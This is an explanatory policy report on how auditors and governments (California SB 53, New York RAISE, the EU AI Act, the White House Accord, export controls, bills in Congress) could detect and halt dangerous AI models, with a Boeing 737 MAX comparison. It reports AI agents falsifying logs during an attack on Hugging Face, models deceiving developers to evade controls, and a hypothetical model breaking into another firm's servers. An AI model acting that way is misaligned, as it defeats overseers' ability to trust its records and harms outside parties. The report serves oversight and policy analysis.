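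An auditor can catch a substituted model by comparing the tested version with the company's deployment records. Catching a model that hides its behaviour is harder, but the Volkswagen case suggests a method. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions while driving on ordinary roads. Auditors could similarly study how AI agents behave during the company's real work, which requires long-term access to internal logs.

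Auditors would also need to know that the logs were genuine, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of theirs. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems. At a minimum, agents should not be able to edit the copy that the auditor reads.

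## Government checks: reporting duties and the power to stop a model

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can usually only report it. A government can order the company to stop, but only if the law allows it and officials learn of the danger in time. By early December 2026, California and the European Union had binding rules for the most capable models, New York's were weeks from taking effect, and six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House. Officials would learn very different things under each arrangement, and few of these rules let anyone order a company to stop.

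### What California would learn

California's SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services two sources of information about a large developer, one of which is a regular summary of risks from internal use. These summaries are unusual because they cover models that nobody has released. They are normally due every three months, but a company can propose a slower schedule. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so even a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the announcement. The law also doesn't entitle the office to see the full assessments or test a model.

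The other source is reports of critical safety incidents, and that term is much narrower than it sounds. In the California Legislature's text, it covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if this results in death or injury
- harm on the scale of a catastrophe
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

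Only the last of these lets the government learn of a danger before it causes harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt. This gap is serious because stealing a model is one of the quickest ways to start a covert project.

Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but SB 53 does not let it halt anything. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

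Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover its first big test, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Some agents falsified records of what they had done, but prosecutors would have had to show that this materially raised the risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

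California pursued OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state could learn far more from the subpoena and the suit than it would have from any incident report, but the suit came four months after the attack.

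The state's rules may not last. In January 2026, the US Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's definitions. Its main improvement is a shorter deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day sets the same deadline, and from 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit. The auditors will check whether a company followed its own procedures, which could be weak, not whether its models are safe.

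The EU's AI Act has a broader reach, as its strictest rules for general-purpose models normally start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, so the Commission may hear of a model while it is still in training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

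The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is much harder to ignore than California's $1 million fine.

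The Act is weakest for models that companies keep for their own use, which may be the most dangerous. Its exemption for research before a model goes on the market limits the Commission as well as whistleblowers, so a company that uses its strongest model only internally can argue that it has no obligations to the Commission. But OpenAI did report the German wiki incident, which suggests that developers don't always take the narrowest view of their duties.

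### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure problems are fixed.

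The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

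None of this is legally binding. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its controls cover training, which most public rules barely touch. In direct response to the summer's incidents, the companies also promise that their models won't access other systems in unintended ways. But findings from the four layers go to the company's own board, and if a board hears of a danger and does nothing, the Accord gives the government no right to find out.

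### An order that took effect within hours

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

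Officials had noticed what they thought was a danger, decided to act and enforced the decision very quickly. It is less clear whether they were right. Anthropic believed they were worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. The company said the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which rival models could also find. It had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, although government testers had spent weeks examining Fable's safeguards before the launch.

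The department withdrew the order on 30 June. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, then got approval for a wide release on 8 July.

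The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime without clear authority from Congress. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order set up voluntary reviews in which the government can get up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners, a compromise between the 90 days in an earlier draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted. The think tank is a harsh critic of Trump but accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to make that power temporary and to require public reasons and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

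A clear process would help safety as well as fairness, because companies that suspect an order reflects a political grudge have a reason to tell the government less. Export controls are also an awkward tool for dangers inside a company, because they restrict foreigners. An American employee could have kept using Mythos 5. Withdrawing a product would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later, because they ran mostly on a model that no customer had.

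### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

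| Proposal | Power to inspect | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Regulator sets up evaluations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator sets up evaluations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies | Can block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
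| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no licence | Must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address internal deployment, because evaluators inside a company could see a model long before its release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI research to be fully automated by 2028. Anthropic's draft would guard better against a politically motivated order, but the proof of imminent catastrophe it requires may arrive too late to be much use.

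### One break-in under each regime

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, a company discovers that an unreleased model has broken into another firm's servers during an internal coding job and copied customer records. The company does business in California, New York and Europe and has signed the EU code. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $5 million.

| Regime | Binding? | Who must hear of it | By when | Who could order a halt |
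|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably nobody | No deadline | Nobody under SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Probably nobody | No deadline | Nobody under the Act |
| EU AI Act and code | The Act is; the code is one way to comply | European Commission, if the breach is serious and the rules cover the model | 6 February | The Commission can require safeguards or a market withdrawal |
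| White House Accord | No | The company's board committee | No deadline | Only the company |
| US export controls | Yes, once Commerce issues an order | Nobody, unless the company has promised to report | No deadline | Commerce, for access by foreign nationals |

The two state laws would apply if the model had also deceived the company's monitors in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. The company would then have to notify New York by 4 February and California by 16 February. The Hugging Face attack unfolded within days, so the damage could be done before even New York's deadline.

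The state attorneys general could still ask a court for an order under other laws, such as those on unfair business practices. They would first have to learn of the break-in, and then persuade a judge while the company's lawyers argued that the problem was fixed. None of these regimes sets a deadline for telling the firm whose records the model copied. Ordinary data-breach laws put most of the duty to notify customers on that firm, which may not know anything has happened.

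The biggest gap in oversight is therefore the second step, reporting. A government could have strong powers to halt a model but never use them, because no rule clearly required the company to notify it.

### The 737 MAX: a regulator with every power it needed

Regulators could still make bad decisions under better laws. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the powers that AI regulators mostly lack. No new type of airliner can carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, and the FAA can ground it at any time afterwards. Yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed.

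The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Congress had encouraged this for years because the FAA was short of specialists and the companies had them. A House Transportation Committee investigation published in 2020 found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed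 a response within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not.

Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

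People inside the company had raised concerns. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. His warning was not about MCAS, but the programme head had the power to act on it and kept production going.

The FAA knew about MCAS after the first crash, so deception can't explain what it did next. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first, before the new software was ready. China grounded the plane the next day, Europe did so the day after that, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

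Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA approves the individual employees at manufacturers who act on its behalf. Managers who put improper pressure on those employees face fines, and manufacturers' staff have stronger whistleblower protection. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do all the work alone. In early 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that retaliation against these employees was still possible under Boeing's structure.

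### How far the parallel goes

AI regulators would depend on companies for expertise at least as much as the FAA did. They would also face the same commercial pressure the FAA faced when Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus. In one respect the Accord is weaker than the FAA system that failed, because its internal teams and auditors represent only the company. Boeing's certification employees legally represented the FAA, which could withdraw their authority.

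Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Engineers largely agree on how to test an aircraft, and independent investigators can read its flight recorders after a crash. Other countries could ground the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA, because it landed at their airports. They have no similar power over a model running in an American data centre.

Certification also controls when an aircraft becomes dangerous to the public, since an airliner can't hurt passengers while it sits in a hangar. An AI model can break into other companies' computers before its developer has decided whether to sell it, so a regulator that copied the FAA and acted only at release would miss much of the risk. U.S. nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site every day, might be a better comparison for internal deployment.

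Stopping an AI model is easier than grounding an aircraft because it causes less immediate disruption. The 737 MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars and left airlines short of planes. A company can switch off an internal model in minutes, and its customers may never notice. But the company will lose ground to competitors, and it will lose more if the model is doing the company's research.

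### When the government keeps the secret

All of these checks depend on the government wanting to know what a company is hiding, but the government keeps secrets about AI too. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress need the full document while they write their own rules.

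A classified AI project would be much harder to see. California's law excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU's excludes military use. An exempt project could still be lawful and controlled, since overseers with security clearances may know all about it. The public would have to rely on inspectors general, congressional committees and courts to oversee it.

Inspectors general investigate their own departments, and many of their staff can read classified files. But the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must get an explanation within 30 days. Presidents can also remove inspectors. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

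Congress controls the money, so a large project can't avoid congressional scrutiny altogether. Before starting a new special access programme, its most closely guarded kind of project, the Defense Department must normally tell the defence committees and then wait 30 days. For the most sensitive programmes, it can limit the details to the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. These members can't easily consult outside experts, and they may not know what to ask about a technical subject.

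Even a determined legislator can give up an inquiry into a secret project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War told him that it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the question. The Army was building the plant to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he used the atomic bomb.

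Congress passed a defence law in December 2025 that created a Pentagon steering committee to study where AI is heading and what risks it carries. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The report could be useful, although the Pentagon will be describing its own work.

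Courts can order a halt, but somebody has to bring a case and show that the project affects them. A company that objects to a government order can do that, as Anthropic has done in a separate dispute with the Defense Department, but an ordinary citizen usually can't. The government can also ask a judge to keep evidence out of a case because it would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court approved this in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little, if anything, about the secret equipment on board.

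The American programme that collected records of millions of phone calls shows how these checks can work together and still fall short. The intelligence committees knew about it, and judges on a secret court renewed it for years. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the people suing couldn't prove that anyone was watching them. That June, Edward Snowden leaked an order for the phone records, which gave others the proof they needed to sue. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme was unlawful, nine years after the secret court first approved it.
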